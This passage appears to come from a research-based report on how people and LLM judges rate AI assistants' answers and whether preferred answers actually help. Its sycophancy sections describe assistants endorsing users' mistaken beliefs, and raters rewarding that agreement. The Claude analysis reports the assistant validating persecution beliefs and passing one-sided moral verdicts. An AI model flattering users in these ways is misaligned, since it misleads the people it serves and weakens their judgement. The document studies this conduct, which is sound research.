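Finally, someone has to decide how large the penalty for an incorrect page should be. A penalty equal to the credit for a correct page happens to fit Pogacar's results, in which the two kinds of list moved accuracy by similar amounts in opposite directions. The researchers could learn this only by recording what students decided. The right penalty might be smaller for specialists who can recognise a false claim, or larger when a wrong decision is dangerous. Once researchers have measured these effects for a given kind of question and reader, they could use correctness labels to compare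 many more systems without repeating the experiment.

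## What are people judging when they rate an AI assistant's answer?

A preference rating covers the claims, advice and tone of an assistant's answer all at once, whereas an assessor can label the relevance and correctness of each of the ten pages a search engine returns. What the rating reflects depends on who gives it and what they can check.

### Who gives the ratings

Paid raters usually score answers to prompts that somebody else wrote. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited raters online and asked them to imagine that they had sent the prompt, then score from 1 to 5 how happy they would be with each answer. Some prompts asked how to do something, but no rater was going to follow the steps. Raters earned £0.30 for each pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than a minute and a half reading a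 prompt and two answers and scoring both.

Visitors to public comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, see two answers from unnamed models, and vote for one. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Chatbot Arena for assistants that can search the web. In seven weeks it collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,700 votes from 11,650 people. Like the query owners in Chouldechova and Mease's experiments, visitors judge answers to their own questions. Some may act on what they read, but others may only be testing the models with questions whose answers they don't need.

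Users of an assistant can also press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button below an answer. They usually want the answer for something, but they have no other answer to compare it with. The ratings come only from users who choose to give them.

| | Paid rater | Visitor to a comparison site | User pressing a thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompt | Usually someone else | The visitor | The user |
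| What the rater sees | Often two or more answers | Two answers | One answer |
| Who bears the consequence | Not the rater | The visitor, if the question is real | The user |
| Time spent | Limited by pay per item | Up to the visitor | Reading, then one click |

None of the three has to check a claim before rating an answer.

### What ratings capture well

For many requests, there is no better standard than people's reactions. Whether a letter of condolence sounds sincere or an explanation is easy to follow depends on the reader, so it makes sense to ask readers. Only 19% of the prompts in Search Arena asked for a fact. The others asked for things like recommendations, analysis or creative writing, for which an answer key would be hard to write.

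Raters also often favour the better answer when there is a factual standard. Miroyan and colleagues put the same model on the ordinary chat site with and without web search, and hid the citations so that they couldn't influence the vote. Across all 544 comparisons, visitors had no clear preference, but for factual questions they significantly preferred the version with search. The researchers attribute this to the more precise dates, names and figures in that version's answers, although they didn't check whether visitors had voted for the correct answers.

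Hosking and colleagues tested whether their raters were paying attention by including some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Raters scored these lower than the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. They also tended to mark the misplaced answers as factually wrong, although an answer to the wrong question can still be factually correct. The researchers suspect that raters first form a general impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge everything else about it.

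### Length and confidence

Miroyan and colleagues estimated the effect of length by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B + b × d)))

Here d is how much longer answer A is than answer B, on a normalised scale, and b is a weight that the researchers fitted to the votes, which was 0.334. If two models have equal scores and A's answer is one unit longer, the formula predicts that A will win 58% of the time. For factual questions b was only 0.156, which lowers the prediction to 54%.

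Hosking and colleagues also found that raters preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. Neither result shows that the preference is a mistake. A longer answer about magnesium may be better because it mentions kidney disease, or worse because the reader gives up before reaching the warning. Formatting may matter too. In the chat-site comparison, visitors leaned towards the model without search for tasks such as editing text, though this difference could be due to chance. Miroyan and colleagues noticed that that model often used lists and headings.

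There is stronger evidence that a confident tone hides errors. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of raters score answers overall and another group check the same answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less, even though the second group had noticed them.

The researchers then changed the tone of the answers by giving the models a hidden instruction to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Paid raters looked for errors in the answers and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group reported a factual error.

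| Hidden instruction to the model | Paid raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Hosking and colleagues found the most errors in the authoritative answers, where the paid raters reported the fewest. The cautious answers contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the answers, so their figures are not an unbiased standard, but that is unlikely to explain an elevenfold gap.

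Raters also gave higher overall scores to answers that seemed more assertive (a correlation of 0.68). The correlation doesn't show whether assertiveness makes an answer seem better or whether raters perceive good answers as more assertive. An answer that honestly tells the migraine sufferer the evidence is mixed could score lower than one that simply recommends a dose.

### Agreement with the user

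An assistant is sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated whether raters reward this behaviour in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features.

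The model predicted 71% of choices correctly on pairs it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

That analysis didn't separate agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, made this distinction in three datasets. They used a language model to label whether each user's claim was valid and to score each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a separate check of 299 answers, the model's labels for whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority label from three people for 92% of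 them.

Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors with their own prompts | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
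| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In each dataset, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This conclusion fits the crowdworkers fairly well, but not the visitors to Chatbot Arena. The visitors' preference for agreement was stronger for invalid moral or interpersonal claims than for valid factual ones. It was also about twice as strong for high-stakes claims (16.3 points) as for low-stakes ones (7.8). Among the crowdworkers, the preference was weaker when the stakes were higher.

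One possible reason is that visitors to the site are judging answers about their own lives. Someone who describes a quarrel with her sister knows more about it than any paid rater, but she also has more reason to enjoy hearing that she was right. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers. But it weakens the idea that having people rate answers to their own questions would solve the problem.

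### Citations

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) studied early versions of four assistants that search the web and cite their sources, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. People rated the answers as highly useful, with averages from 4.34 to 4.62 out of 5, although the citations often failed to support the claims. Answers with more accurate citations tended to get lower usefulness ratings. The researchers suspected that this was because some systems copied closely from the cited pages, which made the citations accurate but the answers less helpful.

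Two years later, Miroyan and colleagues found that visitors to Search Arena preferred answers that cited more sources. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 in the voting formula, and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27. One extra unit of either kind would give an answer about a 57% chance of beating an otherwise equal rival. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. So visitors seem to reward the presence of citations without checking what the sources say. But the analysis is correlational, and answers with more irrelevant citations may also have had other qualities that people liked.

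Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, examined ratings by people better placed to check the answers. In their two datasets, researchers with access to the cited sources chose between answers to scientific questions. SciArena has 12,249 comparisons and ResearchQA has only 169. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when its lead on a feature grew by one standard deviation and the other features stayed the same.

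| Feature of the answer | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Greater variety of sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatches between the text and the reference list | not measured | −10.1 |
| Greater length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

These raters preferred answers with fewer citations, which seems to contradict Search Arena. The conflict arises partly because the researchers counted different things. Miroyan and colleagues counted the sources an answer cited. Hou and colleagues measured the variety of sources separately from the number of citations, so for answers with the same variety, more citations largely means citing the same papers again. Both groups of raters may like a wide range of sources.

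The penalty for mismatches is more encouraging, because it suggests that experts notice when a citation doesn't lead to a source. But raters can see a mismatch from the answer alone, and Hou and colleagues didn't test whether raters opened the sources and noticed when one failed to support a claim. ResearchQA's experts also strongly preferred longer answers, so expertise doesn't necessarily remove the influence of length.

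### Language models as judges

Human judgements are expensive. *LLM-Driven Usefulness Labeling for IR Evaluation* (Dewan, Liu and Shah, 2025) describes one year's search task at TREC, in which assessors spent over 700 hours judging more than 86,000 documents for 50 topics, at a cost of about 15,000 dollars. Researchers therefore increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that replaces the human assessor or rater.

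To judge relevance, the model reads a query and a document and picks a label from a scale. Dewan and colleagues cite work by Thomas and colleagues (2024) that found models as accurate as human labellers at this task. Usefulness is harder to judge because the model also needs information about what the searcher was doing. *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (Wang, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt containing the searcher's background and goal, the text of each page she clicked, how long she read it and the order of her clicks. The model first picks out the very useful pages, then the fairly useful ones, then the somewhat useful ones, and the remaining pages count as not useful. It does this five times with the pages in different orders, and each page gets the majority label.

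Wang and colleagues tested this on pages from the laboratory study behind Liu's baggage example, using the searchers' own usefulness ratings as the standard. GPT-4o's labels correlated with those ratings at 0.38. Outside assessors' labels correlated at 0.35 when they judged usefulness and 0.32 when they judged relevance. The model's lead over the usefulness assessors is small and depends on the measure, since its labels were off by an average of 0.98 points on the four-point scale and the assessors' by 0.92.

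In *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation*, Dewan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found similar correlations on other searches, from 0.19 for a small model to 0.38 for the best one. The models' prompts also included assessors' relevance labels and the searchers' own satisfaction ratings, which a company wouldn't have for most searches. In the shorter study, removing both lowered GPT-4o-mini's correlation from 0.36 to 0.27, so some of the agreement came from these human judgements.

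The models had particular trouble with pages that were relevant but not useful, or useful but not relevant. Within these groups, their labels correlated weakly with the searchers' ratings. Correlations are bound to be low within a group whose ratings are all similar, but a separate usefulness label would be most valuable for these pages. All these tests used models from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

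LLMs that judge whole answers differ in how they respond to style. Hou and colleagues had four models, without access to the sources, choose between the scientific answers that the experts had compared. Three of them preferred longer answers in both datasets, but the fourth, which its developers had trained specifically to judge answers, did not. None penalised mismatched citations as strongly as the experts did.

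In another test, the researchers changed one answer's reference list but not its text. The judges responded to the changes, but not in proportion to how implausible the references were. Changing the publication years to random earlier ones lowered the judges' preference for that answer more than changing them to future years, even though a paper can't have been published in the future.

### Why matching human ratings is not enough

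Developers usually test an LLM judge by how often it agrees with people. This is reasonable if the aim is to replace raters at lower cost, but it can't reveal an error that the raters share, and neither can agreement between human assessors. If all the raters overlook a dangerous dose of magnesium in an answer, a judge that catches it will score lower for disagreeing with them.

Even high agreement says little about outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.8, and the ratings correlate with decision outcomes at 0.3. The correlation between the judge's scores and the outcomes must then lie within

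0.8 × 0.3 ± √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.3²))

The judge's correlation with outcomes could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.81. It could predict outcomes far better than the raters do, or it could tend to favour answers that lead to worse decisions. If the judge matched the ratings perfectly, its correlation with outcomes would be 0.3, the same as the raters'. Researchers have to compare a judge's scores with the outcomes themselves to find out where it falls in this range.

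Wang and colleagues went beyond matching labels and showed that their model's usefulness labels help predict searchers' satisfaction, but satisfaction is only another judgement by the searcher.

### Adjusting scores and changing the raters

The extra term in the voting formula is one way to correct for style. If a model wins 58% of its comparisons against another model only because its answers are one unit longer, the formula attributes the advantage to length and gives both models the same score. A site can then rank models by the adjusted scores.

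Hou and colleagues estimated the strength of 23 models on SciArena while adjusting for citations, length and content, and the resulting order correlated at 0.92 with the site's published ranking. The adjustment made little difference, which isn't surprising because style had only small effects on those experts' choices. It might matter more on a site where visitors' votes depend more on length.

Style adjustment can also remove credit an answer deserves. If longer answers about medicines win because they include warnings, treating length as a bias penalises the warnings. The adjustment can correct only for features somebody has measured, so errors that raters share remain in the scores.

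Asking an LLM judge to ignore style seems to have little effect. When Hou and colleagues added a sentence against length bias to the prompt, at least 97% of each judge's decisions stayed the same. Training may work better. The one judge built for the purpose showed no significant preference for length, but it also differed from the others in ways besides its training.

The researchers' own checks in the assertiveness experiment suggest that expert raters can notice errors that others miss. That comparison mixes expertise with effort, because the researchers checked carefully while the paid raters worked quickly for a fixed fee. When three experts reviewed 100 votes from Search Arena, they agreed with the visitors 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some disagreements may be visitors' mistakes, and others may reflect needs that the experts didn't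 know about.

A rubric, or written list of criteria, can direct raters' attention to particular qualities. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, people who had just checked an answer for errors gave overall scores that depended more on the errors they had found. But a rubric can't make raters aware of errors they have missed. The paid raters in the assertiveness experiment had a checklist with an explicit question about factual accuracy, but reported errors in only 2.2% of the authoritative answers.

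Rubrics for LLM judges have mixed results. Dewan and colleagues gave their judges detailed rules for each usefulness label, and the best model's correlation with searchers' ratings rose from 0.38 to 0.48 on long searches. On short searches it rose only from 0.33 to 0.38, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.21 to 0.09. A badly worded rubric can introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to reward flattery. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the rubrics played these values down.

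Wang and colleagues counted the descriptive words searchers used while rating pages and put the six most common into the judge's instructions as criteria: helpful, detailed, related, encyclopedic, specific and comprehensive. These criteria brought the judge's labels closer to searchers' ratings, including on a second dataset. None of the six criteria is correctness, so a judge could apply them well and still give full marks to a detailed, specific answer about magnesium that is wrong.

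## Do the AI answers people prefer help them more?

To learn whether people prefer the answers that help them, researchers must measure both preference and how much the answers help, using the same answers. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* for plans, the step-by-step instructions that assistants often give when they can't finish a task themselves.

### Choosing one plan and getting another

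The researchers built a website called Planorama, where 126 people worked on 300 questions. Half were maths word problems, and the rest were trivia questions that took several facts to answer, such as which country the sport played by the Auckland Aces comes from. For each question, language models had written two plans that differed in strategy, level of detail or number of steps, without giving away the answer.

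A user first saw the question with both plans and either picked the one she thought would help her answer more accurately and quickly or called it a tie. The site then gave her one of the plans at random, whatever she had picked. It showed her the steps one at a time, beside a calculator for maths or a Wikipedia search for trivia, and she had three minutes to answer. The researchers recorded whether her first answer was right and how long she took. The 12 best users each won an extra 50 dollars as an incentive.

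Users were therefore predicting which plan would work for them, which is a fairer test than asking which one they enjoyed reading. A third of the users skipped the comparison and could switch plans while they worked, though they seldom did. They performed about as well as the others, so stating a preference first doesn't seem to have affected performance.

### Separating a plan's help from its user's skill

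Nobody could try both plans for a question, because she would know the answer after the first. Each plan had only eight or nine attempts on average, and by luck one plan might get better problem-solvers than the other. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each person a skill, θ, and each combination of question and plan a difficulty, β:

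P(first answer is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(-γ(θ - β)))

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with a person's skill and an item's difficulty in place of two answers' scores. The number γ sets how sharply the chance of success changes with the gap between skill and difficulty.

As an invented example, suppose that γ is 1, and that the people who got plan A had a skill of 1 while those who got plan B had a skill of 0. If A's difficulty is 0 and B's is −0.5, about 73% of the first group and 62% of the second will be right. Plan A looks better only because more skilled people used it. Someone with a skill of 0 would have a 50% chance of being right with A and a 62% chance with B, so B is the more helpful plan. The method can separate skill from difficulty because each person made about 35 attempts across many questions and plans.

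A second formula predicts that people take longer when an item is difficult for their skill. Both formulas use the same underlying difficulty. The researchers used times only from correct answers, because someone who takes a long time and still gets the answer wrong may be either confused or persistent. For each question, they labelled the plan with the lower difficulty as more helpful.

### Preferences barely beat guessing

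The table shows how often several possible substitutes for this measurement picked the more helpful plan. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and ties count as half right.

| What chose the plan | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of users | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked which plan would help users more | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o's own success when it followed the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |
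| Six reward models, lowest to highest | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |

With 150 pairs of plans in each column, chance alone could move a figure by about 8 percentage points in either direction, so the users' results are compatible with guessing. GPT-4o's success on the trivia questions is better than guessing, but still a poor guide.

Balepur and colleagues also conclude that reward models predict what users prefer better than what helps them. This was true of all six models on trivia, but only two in maths. On trivia, the models matched the users' majority preference in 60% to 66% of pairs.

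The labels contain errors because the researchers estimated them from so few attempts. If the labels were right for three pairs in four, a user who always knew the better plan would match them 75% of the time, and a user who picked the better plan 60% of the time would match them 55% of the time. Users may therefore be somewhat better judges than the table suggests. The researchers got similar results when they defined help by accuracy alone, by time alone or by simple averages, but those measures come from the same few attempts.

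Because the site assigned plans at random, some users got the plan they had picked and others got the one they had rejected. The two groups were about equally accurate and fast, and this comparison doesn't depend on the labels. The result also weakens the idea that people disagree with the majority because they know what suits them personally, since they should then have done better with the plan they picked.

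### Plans that failed in use

Balepur and colleagues read all 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. Some plans had flaws that appeared only when somebody followed them. For a question about the Auckland Aces, users preferred a plan that looked for the answer with a single search. When one user tried it, the search tool returned a page about a tournament instead. The rejected plan split the job into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it answered correctly.

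In another question, users had to work out how many three-point shots a basketball player averages per game if she scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots in each game. Most users picked a plan that started from her total points. The other plan started by dividing 345 by 15, which left only small sums (23 − 4 − 10 = 9 points, or three shots). Everyone who followed this plan got the answer right first time, compared with 30% of those who followed the popular plan. Both methods are valid, but people make more mistakes with bigger numbers.

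Of 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, most failed because the user or GPT-4o carried out a correct step badly. One user, for example, miscounted the letters in the name Jessica. Checking that a plan is correct would not have caught this problem. Shallow features, such as a plan's brevity and the words it shared with the question, helped predict which plans people preferred but seldom predicted which ones helped.

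The experiment compares plans that were mostly sound. The researchers checked them by hand beforehand, and users often did better with even the worse plan in a pair than with no plan. People might be much better at choosing between a good answer and a bad one. Some of the attention checks asked users to reject a clearly incorrect plan, and only seven people failed any check. All the questions also had a single correct answer, and the plans came from models of 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, but the remaining differences between plans could be even harder for users to see.

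### Mnemonics and computer code

Members of the same team had found a similar mismatch in vocabulary learning. In *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), 45 students learned difficult English words on flashcards, using mnemonics from a language model. One mnemonic links "benevolent" to "benefit", because a boss who gives her employees benefits is kind. When a student got a word wrong, the app showed her one of two mnemonics, and she rated it from 1 to 5. When she got a word right, she saw both and picked the one she thought would help her learn best. The app also counted how many tries students needed before they could type the definition.

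The higher-rated mnemonic taught the word faster in 51% of 73 pairs. The mnemonic that students picked in a direct comparison taught it faster in only 41% of 59 pairs. With so few pairs, chance could easily produce the second figure, so it doesn't show that students tend to pick the worse mnemonic. Individual students' ratings had almost no correlation with the number of tries that followed (−0.06). The app measured learning only within a study session, so a popular mnemonic might still help a student remember the word a month later.

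Programmers can test what an assistant gives them, which should make their judgements more reliable. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 people, mostly computer science students, solve programming tasks for 35 minutes. Some worked without an assistant. Others used one of seven language models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. Participants could run their code against tests at any time.

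The table combines the chat and autocomplete versions of each model, except in the two columns that apply to only one version. People without an assistant averaged 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
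| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance. This conclusion rests largely on CodeLlama-34b, which people liked least although they worked almost as fast with it as with GPT-3.5. But the model people liked most was also the one that saved the most time. Only about 25 to 35 people used each version of a model, and GPT-3.5's was the only statistically significant time saving in the table. The difference in accepted suggestions between the two CodeLlama models could also be due to chance.

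Participants' comments suggest why they disliked CodeLlama-34b. More than half of the comments about its autocomplete version mentioned suggestions that ignored the surrounding code. Its chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others, and people complained about the wait even though it didn't measurably slow their work. Users rated chat significantly more helpful than autocomplete but completed tasks at about the same speed with either. GPT-4o, which the researchers added later without random assignment, got the highest helpfulness rating (6.9) but saved no more time than GPT-3.5.

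### Good medical answers and poor decisions

In these experiments, people could use the assistant's output directly, but in a conversation the answer also depends on what the user types. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden and very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario.

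The 1,298 participants, all living in the UK, imagined themselves in one or two of the scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no assistant. People with no assistant could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly used a search engine or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the group without an assistant at choosing an action, and significantly worse at naming a condition. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high without an assistant. At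 those odds, if 33 in 100 people with an assistant named a relevant condition, about 46 in 100 people without an assistant would.

Information got lost at two points in the conversations. First, users often left things out, as Taylor's library visitors did. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message contained only part of the relevant information. In nine of those 16, the user never added any more. Second, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many users didn't include it in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 39% were correct, so users were only slightly better than the models at picking out the correct ones.

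A doctor rating the models' responses to the full scenarios would have had good reason to prefer them to a layperson's guess. Simulated patients were also misleading. When another language model played the user, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and it did poorly on different scenarios than people did. The experiment used models from 2024, and the participants were not ill. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to know more medicine, but think it is unclear whether the public would do better with them.

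An assistant for professionals can avoid part of this problem by reading the patient's record, so nobody has to describe the case. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studies such a tool, AI Consult, at Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs clinics in Nairobi. Penda first used fixed rules that reminded clinicians what to do for some common conditions, but these couldn't handle the variety of cases. It then tried a language model and saw some qualitative improvements in care after clinicians received its feedback. Penda next needed the tool to step in at important decisions without giving so many warnings that clinicians would start to ignore them. Its observations of the earlier version are weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, but they suggest that a model's knowledge can improve care when a trained person receives it while making a decision and can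 judge it.

Users' ratings can also agree with an independent assessment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered each of 5,960 American adults one of three assistants on Google's health app to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Two followed a structured preparation process, and the third was a chatbot with minimal instructions. People who used the structured versions were more likely to say they felt prepared, knew what to ask and would use the tool again. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations found the structured versions more comprehensive, better suited to each patient's health and about as safe as the chatbot.

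This result comes from recent models and real appointments, and it counts against the view that ratings only reflect style. Users here could tell whether the assistant had covered their concerns, which is much of what good preparation requires. However, they answered the survey straight after the conversation, and the clinicians also judged the conversation, so neither judgement measures whether the appointment went better.

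### Advice that people follow

Following a piece of advice is a stronger sign of approval than rating it highly. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) measured how often people follow an AI's advice and how they feel afterwards. In the trial, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered questions about what they had done since and how they were.

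Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said that they had followed the assistant's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had talked about hobbies, since those conversations also produce suggestions. People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice, and even 62% of those who had described their problem as very severe followed it. The researchers found potential harm in 0.09% of the model's messages, and a filter had stopped those from reaching anyone.

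Discussing a problem temporarily lowered people's wellbeing, and at the follow-up they were no better or worse off than people who had talked about hobbies. So a conversation can lead most people to act without making them better off, on average, than a casual chat would.

The advice may still have been useful. Someone who books an overdue dental appointment has made a good decision, but it may not raise her general wellbeing within three weeks. The casual chat may also have done some good, which would hide a benefit from the advice. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt happier after short conversations with a chatbot than after writing about the same topics in a journal. In one comparison within the trial, 77.7% of people followed the assistant's advice when it had access to their details, compared with 73.6% when it did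 not, and the first group also reported higher wellbeing.

In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts who only read the advice ranked language models' answers above the most popular Reddit replies, both overall and on qualities including effectiveness and warmth. GPT-4o, the model used in the trial, ranked above the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The experts' ranking and the trial's result can both be right, because the trial compared the model's advice with a chat about hobbies, not with Reddit replies.

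How useful an assistant seems can also change with familiarity. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model every day for five days. Some models had information about the user and others did not. Changes in how competent and useful people found the model depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it tailored its advice to them. A rating from the fifth day may therefore partly reflect the four days before it. However, Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment by Landes and others in which participants seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification.

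People can give their highest ratings to conversations that look harmful. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might weaken a user's judgement or control over her life. In some, Claude endorsed a user's belief that others were persecuting her or passed a firm moral verdict on someone it had heard about only from her. In others, it wrote complete personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand but were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

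Users gave higher approval ratings to the conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. The researchers cautiously suggest that what users like in the short term may conflict with their long-term interests. They inferred potential harm from the conversations, so their analysis doesn't establish that these users were worse off later. Users who want reassurance might also give higher ratings whatever the assistant does. But if approval were a good guide to benefit, these conversations should have received lower ratings.

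### Feeling faster

Software developers have more evidence about their own results than people who ask for advice do, because they can see whether the code works and how long they spent on it. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial of AI's effect on developers' productivity. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the trial used real tasks from open-source projects instead of artificial exercises. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, the sixteen developers were experienced and worked on code they already knew well.

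Tasks took 19% longer when the developers used AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Yet the developers thought AI had made them faster, as the blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) points out. They knew how long a task had taken but had to guess how long it would have taken without AI.

METR (2026) no longer found that slowdown when it repeated the experiment with tools from late 2025. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, because the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. The estimates may also understate the time saved, because some developers refused to take part or held back certain tasks, and METR thinks this removed cases in which AI would have helped most. METR concludes in its *February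 2026 progress report* (2026) that recent models speed developers up, but that this type of trial can no longer measure by how much.

So developers who feel faster today are probably right, but they may be wrong about how much faster they are. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found that respondents typically believed AI had made them three times as fast, equivalent to spending 67% less time on the same work. They typically estimated that it had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Looking back to March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown, they put the increase in value at 1.3 times. The survey and the trials involved different people and different work, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, and METR suspects this is because they know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement.

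AI can also help a developer while making more work for her colleagues. *Vibe Coding* reports data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams up to May 2026. Individual developers kept their gains, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. These are growth rates, so we can't tell from them whether the harms outweigh the gains. But a developer could accurately report that AI helps her while her team benefits less than she thinks.

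### What users can check

One might expect people's ratings of an answer to predict how much it helps them only when they can check it. The table groups the main findings by what people could check before giving their opinion.

| Study | What they could check | What they couldn't check | Did opinion match benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planorama | Whether the steps made sense | Whether they would carry them out correctly | Hardly better than guessing |
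| Mnemonics | Whether the link was clear | Whether the word would stick | No sign of it |
| RealHumanEval | Whether the code ran | Time needed without the assistant | For the best model, but not for the least popular one |
| METR, early 2025 | Whether the code worked | Time needed without AI | No, they felt faster but were slower |
| Visit preparation | Whether it covered their concerns | How the appointment would go | Matched clinicians' reviews |
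| Claude conversations | Whether the answer was agreeable | Whether it was fair or wise | Approval rose with potential harm |

Being able to check an answer improves a judgement only if the person checks before judging. In Mozannar and colleagues' autocomplete data, for example, programmers often accepted a suggestion just to see it properly laid out and then deleted it, so the acceptance rate is a poor measure of quality. The researchers therefore also recorded whether an accepted suggestion was still in the code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. The acceptance rate had underrated CodeLlama-34b, but by this later measure both it and GPT-3.5 did better than CodeLlama-7b, which is consistent with the task times.

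A person who has checked an answer still can't tell how much it helped her, because she can't see what would have happened without it. The developers in METR's study could test every line of their code and still misjudge whether AI had saved them time. Similarly, if the migraine sufferer's attacks fall from four a month to two after three months of taking magnesium, she will probably give the assistant's advice the highest rating, but the attacks might have become less frequent anyway.

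## What happens when a model is trained on ratings?

A rater who prefers the less helpful of two answers gets one comparison wrong. Training on ratings makes a model more likely to write whatever scores well, so a small error repeated across many ratings can become a large one that affects every answer the model gives afterwards.

### Picking the top-rated answer

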